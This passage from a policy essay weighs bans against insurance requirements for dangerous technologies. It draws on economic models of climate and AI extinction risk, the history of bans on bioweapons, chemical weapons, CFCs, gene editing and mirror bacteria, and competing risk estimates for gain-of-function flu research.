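The argument for a limit depends on knowing where the threshold is. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested the argument in a model of the world economy in which damage rises extremely steeply once warming passes three degrees. The best limit on emissions outperformed the best carbon tax by more than $600 billion. But each policy was worth over $34 trillion compared with doing nothing, so the choice between them changed the gain by only about 2 percent. The limit did not improve on the tax by more than 10 percent in any version of the model.

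Pizer explains that a limit on emissions does not directly limit the temperature. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a ton of carbon causes, so a safe limit will usually turn out to be stricter than necessary, as will a safe tax. He also shows that if the threshold might lie almost anywhere, the expected damage rises gradually and the case for a limit weakens. Similarly, a government can restrict the computing used to train an AI model but cannot directly restrict how dangerous the model is.

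This near tie should not reassure supporters of insurance. Pizer's carbon tax could rise to whatever level prevented the catastrophe, eventually passing $500 a ton. The premium on a $2 billion policy cannot rise that way, because the policy covers almost none of the catastrophe's losses.

Kaplow and Shavell, in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman's argument holds only if the tax rate is fixed. A government could instead charge nothing for the first 100 units and an enormous tax on any beyond that, and firms would stop at 100 by themselves. This works for firms that can pay, but a judgment-proof firm would ignore a tax bill of $1,000 billion that arrived after the catastrophe. If it had to pay beforehand, it could not exceed 100 units, so the tax would amount to a ban.

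Weitzman's model gives another reason to prefer limits if restraint is most expensive when it is most needed. A firm facing a fixed price cuts back least when cutting back costs it most. Charles Jones (2023) suggests in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI may be like this, because it seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same scenario in which it raises living standards most.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

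Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks when a society that cared about everyone's welfare would stop using such a technology. In his simple model, AI raises consumption by g a year, and each year of use carries a probability δ of human extinction. It is worth continuing as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people become richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

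If AI produces 10 percent annual growth with a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, society should continue until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, society should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33 percent. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a 4 percent accumulated chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it should stop immediately in both cases, because v starts at 6 and 0.02 × 6 is more than 0.10.

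Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society faces the whole risk when it adopts AI. He calculates the largest chance of extinction that society should accept. In one case, AI also cuts the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent.

| γ | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10%, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
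| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, because there is a limit to how much better off money can make anyone. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away.

It would be hard to decide on a ban using these cut-offs. In the 2023 survey of AI experts that Friedman cites, the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5 percent, almost exactly the cut-off for growth alone when γ is 2. Experts who answered 25 percent or more would be near the cut-off even if AI doubled life expectancy. Jones calls the yearly risks in his simple model "completely made up", and he aims to show what the answer depends on.

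The acceptable risk also depends on how much weight future people are given. With less discounting of the future, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent when γ is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because so many future people would live longer. More discounting can lead to equally strange conclusions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the early gains from faster growth may then outweigh extinction, even if extinction is certain to follow eventually.

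Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, which would justify lower cut-offs. Poorer people might reasonably want higher cut-offs because extra income is worth more to them, so a ban that suits rich countries could impose a large cost on poor countries.

The model also leaves out the possibility of waiting until the technology is safer, which is the purpose of a moratorium. If AI would halve a death rate of 1 percent, each year of delay would mean that about 0.5 percent of the population die who would otherwise have lived, and that some growth is lost. Delay would still be worthwhile if each year reduced the chance of extinction by clearly more than half a percentage point, which depends on how people use the time. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential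 Risk?* (2025), Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

### What a regulator must know

Weitzman argues that setting the right price takes exactly the same information as setting the right quantity. That is true when a regulator is looking for the best level of an activity, but choosing between a ban and no ban requires knowing only whether the harm outweighs the benefit. In the earlier example, the technology cost society $540 million a year even with the precaution, including $500 million in expected harm. If its benefits were worth $200 million a year, a ban would be right even if the true expected harm were a third of the estimate. If the true expected harm were a quarter of the estimate, the technology would cost $165 million a year, less than its benefits,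 and the ban would be a mistake.

Setting an accurate premium requires estimating how likely each developer is to cause harm, how much harm it would cause, and how much each precaution would help. An insurance requirement leaves most of these estimates to the insurer, but the government still needs some idea of how large a disaster could be to choose a sensible amount of cover.

The government learns less from its mistakes under a ban than under an insurance requirement. An insured firm that operates safely for years provides some evidence about the danger, but a banned technology produces no record of accidents or benefits. Bans are easier to enforce if a simple test can show whether a firm has complied. Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines, where it is nearly impossible to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but fairly easy to check whether the mine has installed the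 required equipment. Similarly, an inspector may find it much easier to tell whether a laboratory has a forbidden virus than how carefully its staff handle it.

### What bans cost

The most obvious drawback of a ban is the loss of the technology's benefits, which nobody can measure if nobody is allowed to try it. A ban can even lose these benefits without preventing the harm. Sandberg reports that drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on recreational drugs, although psychedelic research is now recovering, and that production and use remain widespread.

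Drug laws also show how hard it is to define what is forbidden. Chemists invent new drugs that fall just outside the legal definitions, and a broader definition would catch more of them but also more harmless chemistry. An insurance premium can rise gradually as an activity becomes more dangerous, but a ban has to set a limit, and firms have reason to work just within it.

Some of the activity will move elsewhere. In 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Private funding continued, and some American states paid for the research themselves to keep it from moving overseas. In the same decade the government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but computer code was too easy to copy and send abroad. (An expensive insurance requirement could also drive developers to other countries, though a firm has less reason to leave if it can pay to stay.)

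A violator may gain when others obey a ban, because it can charge more with fewer competitors. If this raised its gain from $100 billion to $200 billion, the penalty needed to deter it at a 50 percent chance of detection would double from $200 billion to $400 billion. Established companies sometimes seek bans to limit competition. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it.

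Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small facilities, have strong reasons to want it and answer to several authorities. He found no ban that was fully effective. He takes seriously Nick Bostrom's conjecture that if science continues, people will eventually obtain every important technical capability, which would mean that a ban can only delay a dangerous technology.

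Delay can still save many lives. Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and so avoided the epidemics that killed much of the population of the Americas. He advises speeding up protective technologies as well as slowing down dangerous ones. A ban that also stopped research into defences would waste much of the time it gained.

### When no insurer will sell

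An insurance requirement can act as a ban when insurance is unavailable. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which nearly all major oil ports require to have insurance that pays the victims of spills, collisions and injuries. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used financial sanctions to cut off this cover for ships carrying Iranian crude. Tankers could not unload the oil, so their operators stopped accepting it, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

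This worked because ports would not admit an uninsured ship. Frontier AI currently has no equivalent checkpoint, but a law could create one by making insurance a condition of training or releasing a model.

The example is weaker evidence about insurers' judgment, because governments decided to stop the oil and used insurance to do it. The Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is a better comparison, because insurers there were responding to a real danger. They withdrew war cover on March 5, during the war between the United States and Iran, and the financial risk became too great for shipowners even if they could find willing crews.

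If the law requires insurance and nobody will sell it, the requirement acts as a ban, and the developer can proceed only by persuading a sceptical insurer with its own money at risk. This ban ends without a repeal once the developer makes the technology safe enough for somebody to insure, whereas a statutory ban may remain for years because legislators neglect to repeal it.

But insurers may refuse to sell cover for reasons that have little to do with the danger. A $100 billion policy for the developer in the earlier example would cost about $5 billion a year, nearly all of it for capital. If the technology brought society $1 billion a year in benefits and $540 million in costs, it should continue, but the premium would force the developer to stop. Insurers can make the opposite mistake when the required cover is small. If the benefits were only $300 million, society would be better off without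 the technology, but the developer could keep operating by buying a $2 billion policy for $160 million. Insurers' willingness to sell cover may therefore be too strict a test of whether a technology should continue when the requirement is $100 billion, and far too lenient when it is $2 billion.

CSIS also raises the objection that insurers are not democratically accountable and do not have to consider the public interest. It answers that legislation often arrives too late or not at all, and that while Congress debated cybersecurity for decades, companies' security came to depend largely on what insurers demanded. This is a better defence of insurers that set conditions than of insurers that refuse to sell, because a company can improve its security to meet conditions but learns little from a blanket exclusion.

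A government also has to decide whether insurers' refusal to cover a technology is reason enough to prohibit it. In the 1950s Congress rejected Representative Holifield's view that insurers' reluctance proved private reactors too dangerous, and it promised public money instead. Accepting his view would have meant giving up decades of nuclear electricity to prevent a disaster that has not yet happened in the United States. But such disasters are so rare that the record is still too short to show that Congress was right.

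## What past bans on dangerous technologies achieved

Sandberg found no ban that was fully effective, but a ban that people sometimes break can still prevent most of the harm. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call an agreement successful if it restrains what states develop, hold or use, and accept that some of the best agreements have had violators. The table compares five bans on that basis. CFCs are gases that damage the ozone layer. Heritable gene editing changes a future child's genes in a way the child can pass on. Mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet, would consist of mirror images of natural molecules.

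| | What the ban covers | Who had an interest | How others check | Result | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Development, production and possession, since 1975 | Military powers | States report on themselves | Open programmes ended | Secret Soviet programme; American accusations against Russia and North Korea |
| Chemical weapons | The same, and use, since 1997 | Military powers and some weaker states | Inspectors visit stockpiles and chemical plants | 72,304 tonnes destroyed | Syria; British accusations against Russia |
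| CFCs and similar chemicals | Production and consumption, in stages since 1989 | Makers of refrigerators, foam and spray cans | National reports and measurements of the air | About 99 percent phased out | CFC-11 in eastern China |
| Heritable gene editing | Pregnancies with edited embryos, in about 75 countries | A few scientists, start-ups and would-be parents | Rules for clinics and ethics review | Three known births | He Jiankui |
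| Mirror bacteria | Creation, by voluntary agreement among scientists | A few researchers | No system | None exist | None known |

### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its programme in secret. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave other governments no right to send inspectors. Russian president Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the programme had existed.

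The US State Department (2025) believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet biological weapons programme instead of dismantling it, and still has an offensive programme. Members of the convention are supposed to report on their biodefence research each year, and Russia has consistently said it has nothing new to declare. Meanwhile, it has been renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons. The American government also accuses North Korea of running a national programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025).

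These are one government's claims about its adversaries, and the public versions include little of the supporting evidence. The State Department is more tentative about Iran, where it has trouble distinguishing permitted work on medicine and public health from prohibited work. This is difficult because the convention forbids agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look alike, so an observer has to judge what the owner intends.

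Inspections would not remove that difficulty, but they would make a large programme harder to hide. Governments negotiated over an inspection system during the 1990s and failed to agree on one in 2001. Harris notes in *Concluding Observations* that American biotechnology and drug companies opposed visits to their sites.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it. The group has only five days of negotiation left, in December 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by August delegates had settled most of the text on what future discussions of verification might cover. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), members still disagree about exports, because some want easier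 access to biological materials and others want to keep the right to refuse to export them. Even if the group finishes on time, it will mostly have agreed to keep discussing verification, and an inspection system would still be years away.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who visit civilian chemical plants and verify that members destroy their stocks. In July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed that members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, so the two countries held about 97 percent of the total. The United States had ten years to destroy its stock but took twenty-six.

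Inspectors may miss weapons that a state hides, even if they verify the destruction of everything it declares. Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes, after an attack on a suburb of Damascus that American intelligence said had killed more than 1,000 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW organised their destruction. The OPCW later found that Syria's air force had used chlorine and the nerve agent sarin. In 2021 members took away Syria's voting rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

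The inspectors found gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration and said in 2023 that they could not regard it as accurate and complete. But they could not force President Bashar al-Assad's government to disclose what was missing, and they made little progress until it fell in December 2024. *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy* (Guldogan, 2026) reports that they found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in May 2026. The new government has since declared a production facility and two storage facilities that Assad had concealed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August it destroyed 42 chemical bombs under OPCW supervision. Syria had originally declared 26 sites, but the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* says that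 more than 100 others may have been involved.

Britain considers Russia the gravest threat to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accuses Russian operatives of using a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018, in an attack that led to the death of a British woman, Dawn Sturgess. It also accuses Russian forces of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, against Ukrainian troops, and calls for the OPCW to identify those responsible independently. Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons stockpile by 2017, a year before the Novichok attack.

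Police may use tear gas on a crowd, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Scharre and Lamberth call this perverse, but the ban has a practical justification. Soldiers who see a cloud of gas cannot easily tell which gas it is and may reply with something worse.

Despite these violations, the convention has achieved a good deal. Most of the world's declared chemical weapons no longer exist, so nobody can fire them, steal them or let them leak. A violator now has to rely on a hidden stock or on ordinary industrial chemicals such as chlorine, and risks being found out when it uses them.

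### Ozone-depleting chemicals

CFCs are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

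Members of the protocol at first agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out these chemicals completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones, with exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, made about a quarter of the world's supply and had argued against controls, but in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Historians often attribute this change to the availability of substitutes. Chemical companies knew how to make substitutes, but these cost more, and few customers would pay extra while CFCs were still legal. The ban therefore helped create a market for the substitutes, and their availability made the ban tolerable.

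The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members. As more countries joined, those outside lost access to more suppliers and customers, which limited the usual advantage of ignoring a ban that others obey. Rich members have also paid developing countries more than $4 billion to convert their factories. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

The ozone layer is slowly recovering. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, it should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

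The best-known violation involved CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual worldwide emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and made better foam. China took action against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to about their earlier level.

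Researchers could trace the CFC-11 to eastern China without inspecting factories because the gas drifted to instruments in other countries. Detection still took about five years, and the instruments covered too little of the world to locate the rest of the increase. If the same firms had been growing a dangerous virus, air measurements in Korea would not have revealed it.

### Heritable human gene editing

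No treaty bans heritable gene editing worldwide. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. They found no country that expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has included a provision in annual spending laws since 2015 that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such work. The provision blocks the legal route to a clinical trial without making gene editing itself a crime.

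He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV. Two girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. The authorities did not detect the project. Journalists found records of the trial, and He then announced the twins' births in a video. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan. China's rules had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003, but the criminal law did not make it a specific offence until 2021.

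Almost every scientist who commented condemned the experiment, and nobody has publicly announced another such birth since. The ban may be part of the reason, but two other explanations are at least as plausible. Editing can make unintended changes that a child would carry for life, so few doctors would want to try it. Most couples who fear passing on a disease can also have their embryos tested and choose one without it, which leaves them little need for editing.

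Commercial interest is now growing. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos, and another company, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar plans. Preventive says it will not go ahead unless research shows that the method is safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked for places where it could legally work, including the United Arab Emirates. The same year, three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. If a company with that much money gives up or at least waits, that will be better evidence that the ban works than the restraint of scientists who never wanted to edit embryos.

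### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms, like a left and a right glove, and life uses only one of them. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains a right-handed sugar. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect an infection. The viruses and other organisms that limit populations of natural bacteria probably could not attack a mirror bacterium.

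In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and might spread uncontrollably through the environment. Some of them had been working towards creating mirror cells. The group thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody create one or fund attempts to do so unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

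The response since then has mostly been agreement among scientists. In February 2025, participants at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar in California endorsed a statement against creating mirror life, and researchers met in Paris and Manchester later that year to discuss which research to restrict. Few people want to ban mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. It is harder to decide whether to restrict intermediate steps toward mirror life, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins.

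The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid a mirror bacterium intended as a weapon, but it allows biological agents for peaceful purposes. A scientist who built a mirror bacterium out of curiosity might not break the convention, although an accidental escape could be just as deadly as an attack.

Scharre and Lamberth point out that states find it easier to give up a weapon before they depend on it. Similarly, no company makes money from mirror bacteria, and no workers would lose their jobs if governments banned them. The disadvantage of banning a technology early is that nobody knows how it will develop. In 1899 governments banned shells filled with poison gas but did not mention gas released from canisters, and Germany used this loophole in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise governments to define a new weapon by its purpose instead of its technical details. This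 advice would be wrong for mirror bacteria, since a well-meaning scientist could cause the catastrophe. A ban on creating any mirror organism that can reproduce would be clearer, and it would apply whatever method the scientist used.

### Why some bans hold

A ban is easier to negotiate when a technology has few producers, and researchers commonly explain successful bans this way. The explanation fits CFCs and the destruction of chemical weapons, where agreement among a few governments or companies covered most of the supply. But having few producers does not ensure that they comply. The largest violation of the Biological Weapons Convention was by a single government that had helped write it. Bans also become harder to enforce as knowledge spreads, and the CFC-11 in eastern China came partly from small producers that the original negotiators never had to consider.

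Harris emphasises the materials and equipment that a technology needs. Only fifteen countries have plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, the main routes to material for a bomb. For biological weapons, the Australia Group, an export-control group, lists more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment, many of which also have ordinary medical uses. Cyber weapons need only a computer. Governments' success in controlling the three technologies follows the same order, with nuclear weapons controlled most and cyber weapons least. Harris also credits the obvious horror of nuclear weapons and their military origins, which left governments in charge from the start. Syria's use of chlorine as a weapon shows the limit of controlling materials, because countries need chlorine for clean water.

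The availability of substitutes probably best explains the success of the Montreal Protocol. It also helps explain why the United States gave up biological weapons, since it had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. But the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme even though it had nuclear weapons too.

Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrict it. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical ones, yet states have largely given up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs. But gas has some military value, because even the threat of it forces troops to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. States therefore sometimes give up useful weapons, provided the advantage is modest and they fear the enemy would reply in kind. Germany used poison gas extensively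 in the Second World War, but never against countries that could retaliate with it, and Assad likewise used it against people who had no such weapons to use in return.

The military value of a banned weapon can also change. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. They had obeyed it while invasion seemed unlikely, but after Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine they decided that they might need mines. Their withdrawal was lawful, so better inspection would not have prevented it.

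(Low military value cannot explain the restraint on CFCs or gene editing, which armies never particularly wanted. A more general version of the explanation is that a ban holds when the people who could break it lose little by obeying.)

Inspection helped to destroy thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, and the biological convention has no comparable achievement. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a chemical arsenal fills warehouses, while a few vials can restart a biological one. Inspection was not enough in Syria, and the Montreal Protocol worked well without international inspectors in factories. Scharre and Lamberth give several examples of arms agreements that had no formal inspections because states could watch one another by satellite or other means. A ban's success seems to depend on whether outsiders can notice a violation and whether the violator then has something to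 lose. In Syria, only the first condition held for most of the period from 2014 to 2024.

Clear rules also help. Scharre and Lamberth find that states have mostly kept complete bans on a weapon, such as the ban on blinding lasers. States broke rules that allowed submarines and bombers but limited their targets, because wartime commanders kept widening the list of targets. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception, since it worked through gradual limits and exemptions. But a factory manager deciding which gas to buy is under far less pressure than a commander at war, and Scharre and Lamberth find that complicated rules work better in peacetime.

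A ban seems to work when people lose little by obeying it and others are likely to notice violations. No single condition accounts for all five cases, but strength in one of these two can sometimes make up for weakness in the other. CFCs were valuable, but substitutes reduced the loss from giving them up, and the gas itself made violations detectable. Heritable editing is easy to hide in a clinic, but until recently hardly anyone wanted to do it.

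### Do prohibitions last?

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly looks for every large-scale ban on a technology by a nation, culture or religious group in the last 1,000 years, and finds about 40. Japan banned guns for about a century, and Ming China banned ocean-going ships for three centuries. More recent bans have been much shorter. Kelly concludes that bans only postpone a technology, because while one country forbids it, another keeps developing it.

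The evidence that bans are getting shorter is seriously flawed because it comes from a chart that includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began twenty years before the chart was drawn could appear only if it ended within twenty years. Suppose that in every period half of all bans last 10 years and half last 200. In a chart drawn in 2000, bans from 1700 would average 105 years, and bans from 1950 would average 10. The chart would show a steep decline even though the lengths of bans had not changed.

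The biological and chemical weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol are all still in force, so they could not count as lasting bans in his chart. Many of the bans that did end were also unlikely to last. French and English weavers, for example, wanted to stop machines that threatened their income, and such a ban becomes more expensive as the machines improve. More effective nerve gases do not weaken public support for a ban on nerve gas in the same way.

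The five bans in the table are also a biased sample. They are famous, and governments had unusually strong reasons to restrict most of the technologies involved, so they probably have a better record than bans in general. The flaw in Kelly's chart does not refute his broader claim, because nobody can show that a ban will last forever. Kelly, like Sandberg, accepts that a delay can be useful.

### Bans and lack of interest

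A ban has no effect if nobody wanted to do what it forbids. Measuring its effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and there is no record of the latter. Suppose that 10 of 190 countries would build a certain weapon if it were legal, and that 6 of them decide not to because of a treaty. About 98 percent of countries would then comply, but about 95 percent would have gone without the weapon anyway. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that a treaty changed what countries did.

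The order of events does not show how much a ban influenced a country's policy. The United States renounced biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so the convention cannot have caused that decision, though it may have made it harder to reverse. CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?* points to countries that changed their landmine policies without joining the treaty banning them, including the United States, which in 2014 limited its use of landmines to the Korean peninsula. It takes this as a sign that bans influence outsiders, but says that causation is difficult to prove. These governments might have been losing interest in landmines for military reasons.

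Kelly writes that some technologies fade away because few people adopt them. If a government bans one of these technologies, the ban will seem to have worked even though it was unnecessary.

Violations can help show whether a ban restrained people or whether they didn't want the technology anyway. When Chinese foam makers returned to CFC-11, they showed that some firms still preferred it and that the ban had been restraining them. The world used around a million tonnes of CFCs a year before the Montreal Protocol. Because people stopped using chemicals they wanted, the protocol is the strongest evidence that a ban can change behaviour on a large scale. The destruction of chemical weapons is also good evidence, because states paid heavily to get rid of weapons they already owned, though some of those weapons were old and dangerous to keep.

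The evidence for gene editing is much weaker, and mirror bacteria provide none, because nobody can make them yet, with or without a ban. A ban on them could still be useful, since the best time to agree to one may be before anyone has a strong interest in breaking it. But until someone has such an interest, there will be no evidence that the ban can withstand it.

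## Insurance and bans for research that makes viruses more dangerous

Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, but scientists have already made bird flu viruses that spread more easily between mammals, and they wanted to continue the work. The United States has twice stopped funding such research. Three researchers have worked out how to make laboratories pay for the risk instead, so one can compare a ban and an insurance requirement for the same hazard.

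### Bird flu in ferrets

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability. Many such experiments are harmless. The dispute is about experiments on potential pandemic pathogens, microbes likely to spread easily among people and make them seriously ill.

In the early 2000s the bird flu virus H5N1 killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2012 two teams published experiments that had made it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use in place of people in flu research. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, modified H5N1 itself. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, combined it with H1N1, a flu virus that already infects people.

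According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the teams were looking for genetic changes that could warn health officials of a coming pandemic. If the same changes appeared in a virus from a poultry market, a government could start preparing a vaccine before the virus spread among people. Supporters also value the proof that a few mutations can let H5N1 spread between mammals, which nobody could have confirmed without making such a virus.

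In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked at a centre for health security, doubt that the warnings are reliable. A mutation's effect depends on the virus's other genes. One mutation that appeared repeatedly in the H5N1 experiments also turned up in some samples of the 2009 pandemic flu, where it made the virus neither deadlier nor more contagious. Nobody has identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so nobody can check whether the mutations improve predictions.

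They also argue that the experiments should be compared with the best safer use of the same money, such as other flu research, vaccines or surveillance, rather than with doing nothing. A dangerous experiment is worth only what it adds beyond that alternative. This could be little even if the experiment succeeds.

Officials have nevertheless acted on the results. Experts at the CDC, the American public health agency, say they sent teams to Cambodia after finding that H5N1 samples there had mutations seen in the ferret experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby answer in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) that nobody knows whether those strains were more dangerous than average.

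### Two estimates of the risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a laboratory's yearly chance of starting a pandemic by multiplying the chance of an accidental infection by the chance that it would spread worldwide. American records for 2004 to 2010 showed four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over about 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year). That is a 0.2 percent chance of an infection per laboratory per year. They put the chance that one infection with a contagious flu virus would spread worldwide at 5 to 60 percent. The resulting estimate is a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

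Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. If the new virus spread as widely, it would infect roughly 1.7 to 2.7 billion people, and if it killed 1 to 60 percent of them, 20 million to 1.6 billion people would die. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015) gives a corrected expected toll of 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), replied that these records were a poor guide to his own laboratory. He started from a lower rate of infection and then reduced the probability for each safeguard.

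| Fouchier's step | Effect on the probability | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No virus infections in the American records | Less than 1 in 70,000 per worker per year | The total includes bacterial laboratories and people who seldom entered a laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | Divided by 10 | No data support the figure |
| Vaccination | Cut by 65 percent | The vaccine may not work on an engineered virus, and many workers in the records already had such protection |
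| Antiviral drugs | Cut by 80 percent | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Treated workers give off less virus | Divided by 100 | Dividing by 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | Divided by 100 | Past infections have often spread before anyone noticed |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | Divided by 2 | The experiments were supposed to show what could happen in people |

Fouchier puts the chance of an infection that spreads beyond its first victim at between 0.25 and 3 in a trillion per worker per year. With ten workers, he expects this less than once in 33 billion years, which is 30 to 40 million times less often than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for a pandemic. He doesn't estimate a death toll, but considers theirs unrealistic.

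Fouchier's figure is hard to believe. Most of his safeguards work only if an accident happens inside his laboratory and somebody notices it. In three incidents at the CDC, staff removed dangerous material from high-containment laboratories because they thought it was harmless or did not know that a dangerous flu virus had contaminated it. Suppose there is a one in a million chance each year that someone sends the altered virus elsewhere by mistake, and a 10 percent chance that it then starts a pandemic. The risk of a pandemic from this mistake alone would be over 3,000 times Fouchier's highest figure for the whole laboratory.

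Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too, but a rough figure based on real accidents is a better starting point than one made by multiplying many untested assumptions. None of the four infections involved a virus, and four cases are too few to give a precise rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that many of these laboratories have extra safeguards and that an altered virus might kill fewer than 1 percent of the people it infects. They wanted people with no stake in the result to direct the official risk assessment, which would exclude Fouchier.

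### A price for the risk

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes charging for the expected harm to the public. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had recently assessed research that makes viruses more dangerous for the American government, and had put numbers on the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words. Benefits are harder to estimate because nobody can list the possible results of research in advance.

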